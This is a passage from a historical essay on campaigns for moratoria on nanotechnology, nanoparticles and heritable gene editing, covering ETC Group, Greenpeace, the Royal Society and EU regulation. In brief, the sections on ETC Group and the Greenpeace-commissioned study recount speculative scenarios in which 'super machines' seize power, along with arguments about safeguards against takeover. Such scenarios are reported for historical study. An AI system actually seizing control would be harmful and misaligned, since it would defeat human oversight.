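The last step, which the report calls "Atom and Eve", merges living and non-living matter. Carlo Montemagno's team at Cornell University had already begun to do this by attaching a rotating protein from a bacterial cell to a metal propeller 750 nanometres long, which turned about eight times a second. In October 2002 the team announced that it could switch the device on and off. ETC Group feared new biological weapons, organisms that nobody could control, and people partly made of machinery.

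That last fear led ETC Group to human enhancement, a subject that also concerned Fukuyama and Kass. In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on improving human performance, and its draft report recommended a national research programme. ETC Group asked whether enhancement would become a social duty, or even a legal one, and what would happen to the rights of people who remained "un-improved". The President's Council on Bioethics also worried about pressure to enhance, but ETC Group approached the subject through disability rights. Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist on its board, had contributed one of the workshop's few critical papers. He argued that societies decide what counts as a disability, and he wanted them to accept disabled people rather than use technology to remove their supposed defects.

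### What governments were asked to do

ETC Group wanted an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, during which a "transparent global process" would examine their effects on health, the environment and the economy. As worded, the moratorium would not have stopped laboratory research on nanomaterials or, apparently, the sale of those already on the market. The group wanted molecular manufacturing to stop at every stage, including research, in the absence of "broad societal understanding and assessment".

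ETC Group did not say how anyone would know that society understood molecular manufacturing well enough. The Center for Genetics and Society had left the same gap in its moratorium on research cloning. But ETC Group did propose an institution that might have filled it, an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. Reason's *Nanotech Negativism* quoted Mooney's plan for it from *The ETC Century*. The treaty would set the conditions for introducing a technology and for recalling it if it later proved threatening. Mooney hoped negotiations would begin at the 2002 United Nations summit in Johannesburg. The group was still proposing the convention in January 2003, but governments never adopted it.

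ETC Group also wanted the United Nations to set up a body to monitor corporate power and technology together. The UN had disbanded its Centre on Transnational Corporations in the early 1990s and cut back its centre on science and technology, which the group compared to a lobotomy.

ETC Group explains the thinking behind these demands in nine "laws of technology introduction." It says people should first ask about power: who owns and controls a technology, who designed it, and for whose benefit. They should also ask whether there are alternatives, who is liable for harm, and how to recall the technology if it goes wrong. In ETC Group's view, a technology benefits society to the extent that society, especially its most vulnerable members, takes part in evaluating it. The group also argues that no technology is inevitable, that a new one can widen the gap between rich and poor in an unjust society,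 and that none can cure an old injustice such as hunger.

Ownership mattered so much to ETC Group because its campaigners had watched companies patent genes and seeds, and they expected the same to happen with matter. They pointed to Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist who obtained US patents in 1964 on americium and curium, two elements he had discovered. ETC Group reasoned that a company that owned the process for using an element could control everything people made with it.

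Some of these laws make it hard to see how a moratorium could end. According to one, it takes a full generation to comprehend a new technology, but people mostly gain that understanding by living with the technology, which a halt would prevent. The law about unjust societies raises a larger difficulty, because no assessment of nanotechnology would make the world just, even if toxicologists found out whether a nanoparticle damages the lungs. The moratorium is therefore a ban if justice is a condition for going ahead.

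To support its claim about inequality, the group argued that industrial revolutions since the Renaissance had made a few people very rich while making many others poorer, at least at first. Working-class wages in Britain tended downward between 1760 and 1845, and army recruits in several industrialising countries became shorter. Mooney accepted that life had since improved greatly, and that life expectancy in poorer countries had risen from 46 to 63 years since the 1960s. He gave most of the credit to clean water, sanitation and immunisation rather than industry. But immunisation is a technology, and poor people benefited from it before their societies became just. The history is a better argument for protecting people during industrial change than for preventing it.

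### How much came from Joy

*The Big Down* mentions Joy in its opening pages as one of several who had grouped the new technologies together. The US government's list was nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, to which others added artificial intelligence. Joy's was genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The report describes his essay as provocative but does not explain his argument. It calls him the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems in one place and its chief executive in another. He appears again only in the glossary, where the entry for "gray goo" names him among those who had warned about self-copying robots.

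The 80-page document never proposes relinquishment, and its passage on grey goo relies on Drexler. Its section on molecular manufacturing covers four pages. In his earlier pages on nanotechnology, Mooney had compared self-copying machines to the sorcerer's apprentice, citing Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had also alarmed Joy. He credited Jerry Mander with an early warning about the new technologies in 1991.

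Mooney finished *The ETC Century* four months after Joy's essay appeared, so he could have read it, and Joy certainly made grey goo more famous. The group's demand to stop molecular manufacturing in the laboratory is the most likely sign of Joy's influence, since it came later and concerned the machines he feared. But the group had other sources for the idea, and its proposed moratorium on nanomaterials was not based on fears of self-replication.

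Unlike Joy, who worried about small groups and lone individuals, Mooney thought that a few companies and governments would gain so much power that nobody could oppose them, which he called the "death of dissent". He also warned that governments would use the dangers of nanotechnology as an excuse to control society. This warning is a serious objection to the inspections Joy wanted. It also applies to ETC Group's own demand, because somebody would have had to check that laboratories were not working on assemblers.

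### Green goo and the prince

ETC Group thought that grey goo distracted people from a more likely danger, which it called green goo. Whitesides had said that imitating even the simplest living cell would be a "staggering accomplishment". The group agreed, but replied that engineers could use existing cells, which already copy themselves. If engineers put modified cells to work in factories or combined them with machinery, they would have the self-copying that Smalley called impossible in a mechanical robot.

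This was a clever move because it made the dispute between Drexler and the chemists largely irrelevant. Its weakness is that living things also have limits. Bacteria can double faster than Drexler's imaginary machines, yet they have not covered the Earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The report says human engineering might make an organism more powerful, but doesn't explain how the organism would escape those limits. It also uses "green goo" both for organisms that multiply out of control and for industry's takeover of living things, though only the takeover was clearly under way.

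In late April 2003, a British newspaper, the *Mail on Sunday*, reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, apparently after reading ETC Group's work, and wanted scientists to discuss it. The press focused on grey goo, which allowed scientists and officials to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction, although the group's most immediate demand concerned particles in sunscreen. In July 2004, the prince wrote in *The Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He was concerned about products reaching the public too soon, and recalled the drug thalidomide, which caused birth defects.

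The group used the attention to turn the discussion back to nanoparticles. ETC Group's *Size Matters!*, dated 29 April 2003, argued for a global moratorium and noted that some of the sunscreens containing nanoparticles were for babies. It warned scientists that their field might suffer irreparable damage if they did not support a halt. The group argued that an industry that could not handle nanoparticles safely would have no credibility when it moved on to anything more sophisticated.

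But ETC Group still warned of the more distant danger, writing in the same paper that molecular manufacturing now looked "more likely and closer at hand". In a communiqué about what it called the "Goo brouhaha", it accepted that grey goo might sound like science fiction but insisted that green goo was a real cause for concern. It wrote that regulators had already made one mistake with nanoparticles and that a second might be unforgivable. These warnings probably made readers less receptive to the group's practical case, since anyone who thought green goo as fanciful as grey had a reason to distrust the toxicology as well. In later years the group campaigned against gene drives, which really are designed to spread through living populations.

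### Objections to the moratorium

*Reason* had attacked *The ETC Century* in 2001, when Mooney was still asking only for ground rules and a treaty. It pointed out that he listed the benefits enthusiasts promised, including an end to hunger, pollution and most disease, and asked what the problem was. Mooney had also conceded that if nanotechnology worked, the limits to growth might recede by "a few billion years". *Reason* argued that a slow international treaty process would deprive people of these benefits.

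ETC Group replied in *The Big Down* that it had heard the same promises about genetically modified crops. It said that biotechnology had so far "fed the corporations", and that the poor would be the last to gain access to nanotechnology and the first to lose jobs. It considered it naive to expect a technology that poor people do not control to serve them. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that inventions reach the poor by themselves, but a less convincing reason to stop an invention that might reach them. The report lists Argonide, a Florida firm using nanomaterials to filter bacteria and viruses out of drinking water. A moratorium could have delayed the next filter of that kind, and the group did not weigh that possibility.

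*Reason* also argued that engineers could prevent grey goo by building nanobots that ran only on fuel supplied by the manufacturer. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, had argued that a laboratory accident could not produce dangerous replicators, because somebody would have to spend years designing them, and that careful monitoring would detect an outbreak early. These arguments address accidents well, but they are weaker against Mooney's other fear, that a government or terrorist would build such a machine on purpose.

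The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group that took molecular manufacturing seriously, warned that a moratorium would drive research underground. This objection is weak against the halt on nanomaterials, because a company cannot easily sell a product such as sunscreen in secret. It is much stronger against the demand for a laboratory moratorium. ETC Group itself reported that more than 30 governments had nanotechnology programmes and that the US military was funding some of the work. A country that obeyed the moratorium would have had to trust its rivals to do the same. Joy had acknowledged how intrusive the inspections would be, but *The Big Down* proposes a treaty without explaining how anyone would enforce it.

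Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, disagreed with ETC Group more respectfully. It wanted molecular manufacturing to go ahead under guidelines that would make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature and stop working on a set date. ETC Group called Foresight "decidedly pro-nano", but listed it among the organisations monitoring the technology and recommended its guidelines as "powerful reading" on the hazards. The two groups agreed about what might go wrong, but Foresight trusted engineers to design the danger out, while ETC Group wanted the public to decide first whether they should try.

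### Robots, artificial intelligence and corporate power

Mooney wrote a good deal about intelligent machines, mostly as tools that powerful people would use against everyone else. In *The ETC Century* he repeated Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain within the first quarter of the century. He feared surveillance, in which neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns, might one day listen to and understand every telephone call in a country. This was one of his better forecasts, since software can now transcribe and search speech on a huge scale.

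He expected similar machines to change war and work. Drawing on papers by a US defence contractor, he described tiny robots that could slip behind enemy lines, report what the generals said and kill them. Robots on large farms might plant and harvest without farm families. If neural networks could run factories and farms, employers would need fewer workers. Brain research might also let employers alter the interests and skills of the workers they kept. He wrote that anyone who could do that could also win elections or abolish democracy.

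*The Big Down* comes closest to the AI risk advocates in a short chart of possible catastrophes. Along with grey goo and green goo, it describes "blue/gray goo", in which increasingly capable "super machines" come to run much of society and the natural world. In the end they either seize power themselves or serve a corporate elite that nobody can resist. Elsewhere the report mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that people may have to merge with machines to avoid being taken over by them. But the group did not explain how machines might seize control or what would prevent it. The discussion beside the chart turns to the elite, which it calls "Big Cyborg Brother".

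The difference affects what a campaigner should ask for. If the danger is that a company will control the machines, breaking up the company or putting the machines under public ownership may remove that danger. Neither would help if nobody could control the machines. Mooney's proposed treaty would have covered artificial intelligence and robotics, according to *Reason*, but ETC Group did not ask for a separate halt to either.

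ETC Group's more recent work on AI has stayed close to its earlier subjects. In 2024 it published *Black Box Biotechnology*, a paper on the use of AI to design genes and proteins, with the African Centre for Biodiversity and the Third World Network. The title refers to how hard it is to know how an AI system reached its design. The paper focuses on the living things that might result, and on inequality and inflated promises in the industry that makes them.

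## Greenpeace, the Royal Society and the narrowing of the nanotechnology demand

The larger organisations that followed ETC Group in taking up nanotechnology made narrower demands. Greenpeace wanted companies to stop releasing nanoparticles until scientists understood the hazards. Friends of the Earth wanted certain cosmetics withdrawn from sale. European governments eventually required tests and labels. Greenpeace also paid for an early environmentalist study of artificial intelligence, but made no demands about AI as a result.

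### The debates and the Imperial College study

In April and May 2002, Greenpeace and the magazine *New Scientist* held four public debates. The third covered nanotechnology, AI, robotics and biotechnology, and the organisers asked the speakers whether people would notice that they had handed control of their lives to their creations. According to a summary by Greenpeace (2002), Ian Pearson of BTexact, a British telecommunications business, was the speaker whose views were closest to Joy's. He warned that more and more technologies could cause human extinction and would be cheap enough for any unhappy, suicidal teenager to use.

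None of the speakers in that summary asked for research to stop. John Turney thought attempts to constrain life-extending technology were bound to fail. The science fiction writer Brian Aldiss thought human curiosity made androids inevitable. Robin Grove-White said genetically modified food had shown that the public would no longer trust official assurances while experts dismissed its questions about power and responsibility as irrational.

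Greenpeace had struggled to find speakers who could give an overview of the new technologies or their effects, so it commissioned one from Imperial College London. For the resulting review, *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall, 2003), Alexander Huw Arnall read government strategies, industry forecasts, press reports and campaign literature, including ETC Group's, and interviewed five specialists. For both nanotechnology and AI, he described the research, the products, the hype and then the risks.

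According to figures in the study from Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnology researcher at Rice University, the US government was spending $710 million on its nanotechnology programme in 2003, and less than $500,000 of that went to studying environmental impact. Colvin thought the incentives were wrong, because a scientist gained more by showing that a nanomaterial could cure a disease than by showing that it could cause one.

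A year later, a US official gave a figure of 11 per cent, or $106 million out of $961 million, according to ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004). But the $106 million also covered research into useful applications in medicine and the environment, so this figure measures something different from the earlier one and does not show how much was spent looking for harm.

Arnall discussed the danger of runaway self-replicating machines, relying on Robert Freitas, who compared building one to building a car that could drive off-road and fuel itself from tree sap. Arnall thought the danger was slight but still worth guarding against.

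Arnall did not support ETC Group's moratorium. He accepted that it followed from a precautionary view, but wrote that a halt imposed from outside seemed "both unpractical and probably damaging at present". He thought a ban would be hard to define or enforce because nanotechnology covered so many sciences, and that it might drive research underground. He preferred modest regulation and far more research into risks, paid for by industry. The problem of definition is a good objection to halting a whole field, but a much weaker one to halting a particular use, such as nanoparticles in face cream.

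Industry reacted as though Greenpeace had asked for a ban. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, called the study "industrial terrorism", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Greenpeace wades into nano debate with report that calls for caution* (2003). Rob Atkinson of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, said that Greenpeace would have picketed Thomas Edison's laboratory in 1900.

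### What the study said about artificial intelligence

The second half of the study distinguishes between strong and weak AI. Strong AI would solve problems and achieve goals as well as people do. Weak AI models some aspects of human behaviour for practical purposes, such as detecting credit card fraud. Arnall wrote that many researchers considered strong AI "neither particularly likely nor even desirable".

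Arnall described two philosophical objections to strong AI. Hubert Dreyfus argued that much common sense is know-how, like riding a bicycle, which nobody can learn from a book or easily turn into symbols. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Arnall acknowledged that both arguments had convincing rebuttals, and thought many of the real obstacles were more mundane. Software was not improving as fast as hardware. Robots were poor at recognising objects and lacked the dexterity of a human hand. A machine developed alone in a laboratory might also never become very intelligent, because it would have no similar machines to learn among.

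He concluded from this that "we will not see full AI in our lives", because it would take a long series of conceptual breakthroughs. A few pages later he said only that this conclusion was likely, and that he did not mean to dismiss strong AI as mere science fiction. In his general conclusion, he expected AI to keep struggling for funding for some time.

These forecasts proved too pessimistic. Arnall wrote that neural networks had come nowhere near replacing programs built from explicit rules and symbols, but neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems. In his foreword to the study, Doug Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist in Britain, wrote that extracting meaning from ordinary language remained "way off". Computers now do this routinely. Such pessimism was common among AI researchers at the time, after decades of broken promises. Parr also noted that neural networks are so complex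 that people generally can't follow how they reach an answer, a problem that still worries AI researchers.

Arnall also considered whether machines might take over. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, Nicholas Albery of the Institute of Social Inventions had sought support for an international commission to "monitor and control" AI. Arnall sided with Albery's critics, including Chris Malcolm of Edinburgh University, who argued that people who see one attribute of a living creature in a machine wrongly assume it has all the others. A word processor, for example, would not sulk however intelligent it became. Malcolm's argument, like Kass's view of the soul, does not show that an intelligent machine would be harmless.

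Arnall's other authorities, Whitby and Oliver, thought that predictions of a tyrannical takeover were wrong because designers could build in safeguards. Perhaps the most important was to leave final decisions to a human. A page earlier, Arnall had described plans for weapons that might leave people out of the decision to kill. Weapons that did so would lack this safeguard, but he did not connect the two points. Whitby and Oliver thought people were more likely to slide into depending on machines, which is closer to the fear about delegation that Fukuyama expressed in 2025.

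Arnall was more worried about what governments would do with weak AI. The US Defense Department was developing software to search huge stores of government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. It also hoped to have unmanned combat aircraft in service by about 2008. He quoted Gary Chapman's warning that autonomous weapons would be the first machines given responsibility for killing people without human supervision. Another difficulty was that nobody could realistically test the planned US missile defence system except in a war.

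The study comes closest to a moratorium on AI in this discussion of surveillance. Arnall cited a recommendation that the United States at least suspend one of the data-searching programmes until Congress had reviewed it and created safeguards. In September 2003, concern about privacy led Congress to cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, the wider AI project that included this programme. That ended the project in its original form, although some of the research continued in the intelligence agencies.

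Arnall thought 2003 was the right time to begin a public debate about weak AI, since the software was spreading unnoticed inside other products. He doubted the debate would change what companies or armed forces did. For strong AI, he thought the tools needed to begin a debate did not yet exist.

Parr agreed that spying was "far more likely" than rule by hyper-intelligent robots, but he made no specific demand about either in his foreword. A probable reason is that Arnall had classed the near-term problems of AI as mainly ethical, while nanotechnology might also pollute. Parr's central question for Greenpeace was about unintended environmental harm, with pesticides as his example, and AI in 2003 posed no obvious harm of that kind.

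Joy's influence is hard to find here. Arnall relies on other writers when he discusses grey goo and robot takeover. Parr mentioned that a single virus writer or a biochemist working with anthrax could cause enormous trouble, which was one of Joy's fears. But he used the point to ask how much more damage people with greater resources could do, which led him back to the corporate and military power that worried ETC Group.

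### From nanotechnology to nanoparticles

Parr took a much stricter position on nanomaterials than the study he was introducing. He wanted a citizens' jury to advise on research priorities, but he thought it was clear without a public debate that companies should know the basic dangers of a new material before selling it. He wrote that nanomaterials should be treated as hazardous until shown to be otherwise. His model was a chemicals law then under discussion in the European Union, with its rule of "no data, no market".

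This rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as the Wingspread statement had, but it does not by itself stop anything, because a factory can handle a hazardous substance with masks and filters. Within two months Greenpeace went further, explaining in Semiconductor Digest's *Without a reality check, claims of nanotech's benefits are a con* (2003) that it wanted "a moratorium until the hazards are characterized and understood", not a ban. The following week, Greenpeace UK's *Nanotechnology* (2003) called for a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that this was safe.

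Greenpeace UK took no position on nanotechnology as a whole because the uses were too varied. It hoped some of them would produce efficient lighting and cheap solar cells. Arnall had cited this variety among the objections to a moratorium, and Greenpeace responded by targeting only part of the field.

The two statements set different conditions for ending the halt. A particle that scientists understood thoroughly and found poisonous would meet the September condition but not the October one. Greenpeace probably meant the stricter October condition. It had also said in September that a manufacturer should supply evidence that a substance was harmless, "not proof because that's impossible". This concession was useful because regulators can decide how much evidence is enough.

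Others were narrowing the demand in the same way. Caroline Lucas, a Green member of the European Parliament, hosted a seminar in Brussels in June 2003 where Parr and ETC Group's Pat Mooney spoke. She said Europe needed at least a moratorium on products applied to the skin, according to Times Higher Education's *Nanotechnology* (2003). Mooney said some South African scientists handled nanoparticles as if they were the AIDS virus, while some researchers elsewhere wore only a thin mask, which he compared to using a volleyball net against mosquitoes.

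By 2004, ETC Group was saying that its moratorium would last until governments adopted "best practices" for research, a much easier condition to meet than its earlier ones. A regulator could meet it by issuing a handbook, and the US workplace safety institute was already writing one.

### The academies' recommendations

On the day of the Brussels seminar, the British government asked for a study of nanotechnology's benefits and risks. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published it on 29 July 2004 and concluded that many nanotechnologies posed no new risk to health. Almost all the concern was about manufactured particles and tubes that are free to move, such as those in a powder or cream, rather than fixed inside a solid such as a computer chip or tennis racket.

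They recommended that factories and laboratories treat free nanoparticles as hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as possible, which was close to Parr's rule. They opposed releasing the particles to clean up polluted groundwater until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also recommended that regulators treat the nanoscale form of a chemical as a new substance, because its toxicity could not be predicted from that of larger particles. In consumer products, they wanted a scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies used them, and labels to list them.

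The academies saw no case for a moratorium on making nanomaterials in laboratories or factories, provided that the government regulated them and paid for research along these lines. A general halt would have stopped much work that involved no free particles, and would have made the hazards harder to study, since toxicologists need particles to test.

Campaigners could still claim a partial victory. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group critical of big business, argued that requiring a safety assessment before sale amounted to a moratorium on new consumer products containing nanoparticles until the rules were ready. That was a fair description for a company about to launch a skin cream. But the academies would have allowed each product to be sold once it passed its assessment, which ETC Group's original moratorium would not have done.

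The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's rejection of a moratorium also depended on the government following their advice. In their *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (2006), the academies expressed "disappointment and concern" at how little progress the government had made. By their own reasoning, the case for a temporary halt became stronger if the government did not adopt the measures that made a moratorium unnecessary.

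Self-copying machines became less important to this debate. The academies found no evidence that anyone could build them in the foreseeable future. That summer, ETC Group reported, Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need them. Small fixed factories could join tiny blocks into larger ones, like robots on an assembly line, without copying themselves. Drexler, who had given Joy the idea of grey goo, still thought self-replication was possible but no longer considered it necessary to the technology.

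### Friends of the Earth and the bathroom cabinet

Friends of the Earth built its nanotechnology campaign around products people put on their skin. *Nanomaterials, Sunscreens and Cosmetics* (Miller 2006), a report for its Australian and American branches, listed 119 sunscreens, cosmetics and other personal care products that contained nanomaterials. Seven were face creams with fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. Robert Curl, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, said he would avoid such creams until scientists understood the risks better. A speaker at a toxicology meeting asked roughly 200 colleagues whether they would use one, and fewer than ten said yes.

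Friends of the Earth wanted companies to stop releasing new personal care products with engineered nanomaterials and to withdraw those already on sale. The halt would last until independent scientists had reviewed and published adequate safety studies, and governments had passed adequate rules to protect the public, workers and the environment. Although people could disagree about what was "adequate", scientists and legislators could meet these conditions. Miller cited the academies' call for safety assessments in support. However, the academies had not asked for the more disruptive half of the demand, a general withdrawal of existing products.

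The evidence in Miller's report varied in quality. Titanium dioxide and zinc oxide, the usual minerals in sunscreen, can damage cells in a dish when exposed to ultraviolet light. To harm someone wearing sunscreen, they would have to reach the living cells beneath the outer layer of dead skin. Miller acknowledged that most studies had found they did not reach those cells, while at least two pilot studies suggested they did. She argued that researchers had paid too little attention to sunburnt or broken skin.

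The case against fullerenes relied partly on an experiment in which they appeared to cause brain damage in fish. In 2007, Theodore Henry and colleagues repeated the exposure with zebrafish larvae and traced the harm mainly to breakdown products of the solvent used to prepare the fullerenes. Their results undermined one of the campaign's most alarming findings but did not show that fullerenes were safe to apply to the skin.

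In May 2006, Friends of the Earth and the International Center for Technology Assessment, an American campaign group, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration to control nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics more tightly. They threatened to sue if the agency did not act within 180 days, according to *Groups challenge FDA on nanoparticles* (2006). The following year, Friends of the Earth published a guide to sunscreens without nanoparticles and urged shoppers to write to the manufacturers, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Friends of the Earth call for moratorium on nano sunscreens* (2007).

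The campaign itself risked discouraging people from using sunscreen, which helps prevent skin cancer. In a 2012 survey for the Australian government, some people who had heard warnings about nanoparticles said they were less likely to use any sunscreen. Friends of the Earth had recommended switching brands rather than going without, but people frightened by the warnings may not read its list of alternatives.

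Meanwhile the campaigners had agreed on a common programme. Friends of the Earth and two allied groups held a meeting in Washington in January 2007, whose participants spent the next six months drafting a statement. More than 70 groups on six continents eventually endorsed it, according to the Center for Food Safety's *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials* (2007). The coalition set out eight principles (Bergeson, *International Coalition Urges Nano-Specific Regulations*, 2007). They covered precaution, compulsory rules specific to nanomaterials, public and worker health, the environment, openness, public participation, wider social effects and manufacturers' liability.

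Under the first principle, governments would prohibit the sale of untested or unsafe nanomaterials, and manufacturers would have to show that their products were safe. The statement still covered ETC Group's concerns about ownership and effects on poor countries. But its main practical demand was for regulation, and it allowed tested products to be sold.

### The rules that followed

No national government adopted a general moratorium on nanotechnology or nanomaterials. Britain came closest, with a voluntary moratorium on one use, the release of nanoparticles to clean polluted land and groundwater. This followed the academies' advice and matched what Greenpeace UK had asked for in 2003. Engineers elsewhere, including in the United States, kept using iron nanoparticles for this purpose, so Britain's caution may have had environmental drawbacks.

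Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution considered a wider halt in 2008 and found no grounds for one. It had no evidence that manufactured nanomaterials had harmed people or the environment, but laboratory results worried it enough to call the existing rules inadequate. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Urgent need for new testing and regulation for nanoparticles, says Royal Commission* (2008) described two gaps in REACH, the European chemicals law that Parr had hoped would enforce "no data, no market". Companies could treat the nanoscale form of a chemical like its ordinary form, and the law exempted anyone who made or imported less than a tonne, an amount that can contain a great many nanoparticles.

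The European Union then built its controls product by product:

| Area | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Labels mark nanoscale ingredients "(nano)"; companies notify officials before sale; nanoscale sunscreen filters, colourants and preservatives need approval | 2013 |
| Food | Labels mark engineered nanomaterials "(nano)" | 2014 |
| Food | Engineered nanomaterials need approval as novel foods | 2018 |
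| Chemicals | Companies registering a substance under REACH must give safety data on its nanoscale forms | 2020 |

These rules gave the campaigners much of what they had asked for in 2007, at least on paper. Under the cosmetics rules, the EU banned several nanoscale ingredients during 2025, including forms of gold, platinum and copper, because its scientific advisers had concerns about their safety. The tonne threshold in REACH remains. In July 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the separate notification for cosmetics as part of a plan to simplify chemicals law.

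The United States did much less. The Food and Drug Administration rejected most of the 2006 petition in 2012, after the groups sued to get an answer. In its 2014 guidance, the agency did not judge nanomaterials as a class to be safe or harmful, and it encouraged companies to consult it. A 2017 Environmental Protection Agency rule required companies to report what they knew about the nanomaterials they made, but not to carry out new tests.

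### What the toxicologists found

The early comparison between carbon nanotubes and asbestos was partly right. In 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight tubes caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest. These results justify careful handling in factories. They are also a reason not to apply a single rule to all nanomaterials, since even carbon nanotubes can differ so much in their effects.

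Most later studies found that the titanium dioxide and zinc oxide particles in sunscreens stay on the surface of the skin or in its outer dead layers. European regulators allow both as nanoscale sunscreen filters, but not in sprays that could carry the particles into the lungs. In 2023, the EU's scientific committee could not conclude that fullerenes were safe in cosmetics, because too much of the evidence was missing and it could not rule out damage to DNA. In 2006, Friends of the Earth had overstated what scientists knew about fullerenes, but it was right that companies were selling them without adequate tests.

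The sharpest disagreement is about titanium dioxide, a white food colouring that contains both nanoscale and larger particles. In 2021, the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the colouring safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it from food in 2022. International experts advising the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reviewed the evidence in 2023 and kept their view that it was safe at the levels people eat. The United States still allowed it in 2025.

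The EU did not have to show that the colouring had made anyone ill, so its ban is close to Parr's rule that a material is hazardous until shown otherwise. It treated titanium dioxide powder differently, classifying it in 2020 as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. Manufacturers challenged the classification, and in August 2025 the EU's highest court upheld its annulment because officials had misjudged the main study behind it.

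## Later moratoria on editing embryos and wild species

By 2007, campaigners on nanotechnology were settling for tests and labels, but people in genetics kept calling for a halt. Some wanted to stop changes to the genes that children inherit, and others wanted to keep engineered genes out of seeds, insects and wild species. The first demand won far more support, and by 2025 even the gene therapy industry was asking for a ten-year moratorium on such changes. That October, one of the world's largest conservation bodies rejected a moratorium on engineering wild species, reportedly by a single vote.

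### Treaties before the technique

European governments banned heritable changes to the human genome before anyone could make them reliably. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention of 1997 permits a change to the genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. Because this second condition concerns only the aim, the treaty does not forbid cancer treatments that also damage sperm. The ban does not depend on safety, so it would rule out even a perfectly reliable heritable cure.

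Around thirty countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, but both have their own laws against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2022 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed Article 13 and decided that the conditions for changing it had not been met.

George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, wanted a global treaty. After a conference in Boston in September 2001, he, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi published a draft, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002). It would have required countries that joined to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose inheritable genes had been deliberately changed.

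Their main reason was fear of violence between engineered and ordinary people. They expected engineered people to regard everyone else as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and they thought ordinary people might attack first. In their view, this "predictable potential for genocide" made species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

Nick Bostrom replied in his 2005 article on posthuman dignity that enhancement would probably not produce two separate camps. People would have different modifications to different degrees, and many would overlap in ability with unmodified people. That is a good objection to the word "predictable". History complicates both sides' arguments, however, because people have committed genocide against neighbours who hardly differed from them genetically. Small differences are evidently enough, so a ban on engineering would remove only one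 of many possible pretexts.

The language recalls Joy's, though Annas, who had been urging Congress to restrict cloning since 1997, feared human hatred rather than organisms that multiply. The Center for Genetics and Society asked senators for an international convention in the same spring. But the draft treaty did not restrict research cloning, so anti-abortion groups had little reason to support it. Governments at the United Nations were negotiating only about cloning, and they failed to agree.

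### A clause in a spending law

The question became urgent after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported using it on 86 human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The intended repair appeared in only a few, and the team also found unintended cuts.

A month earlier, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues had asked scientists to stop such work voluntarily, in the *Nature* article *Don't edit the human germ line* (2015). Lanphier ran Sangamo, a company developing gene-editing treatments that patients would not pass on to their children, and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group. He and his colleagues argued that embryo editing was dangerous and that a public outcry over it could hold back treatments like Sangamo's. Their concern about an outcry was self-interested,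 but that does not make their safety argument wrong. Because the appeal covered laboratory research as well as pregnancies, it was one of the few after 2000 that came close to relinquishment in Joy's sense.

Most scientists preferred something weaker than a ban. In December 2015, an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to use edited embryos for a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The Center for Genetics and Society wanted governments to prohibit such pregnancies, and gathered more than 150 signatures for an open letter before the meeting.

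Congress acted within weeks, through a clause in the annual spending law. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and it may begin the trial if the agency does not object within 30 days. The clause forbids the agency to acknowledge any application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start. Privately funded laboratory research remains legal.

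Religious conservatives had more to do with the clause than scientists did. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican who opposed abortion, chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the agency's budget. The House committee also wanted experts from religious institutions to help review scientific advice on the subject. Yet the clause takes no position on the moral standing of the embryo, and supporters of abortion rights could accept it. When a House subcommittee left it out of a draft in 2019, the full committee put it back.

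Because the clause is part of a spending law, it lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has repeatedly done. *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025) describes heritable editing as banned in the United States. That is true in practice, but the ban depends on an instruction to one agency that a future Congress could drop without debating the ethics.

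Britain's Parliament, by contrast, approved a related technique in 2015. Some mothers pass on disease through their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Doctors can move the nuclear DNA from such a mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way passes the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society had warned in *Nature* in 2013 that the technique was a slippery slope towards germline modification.

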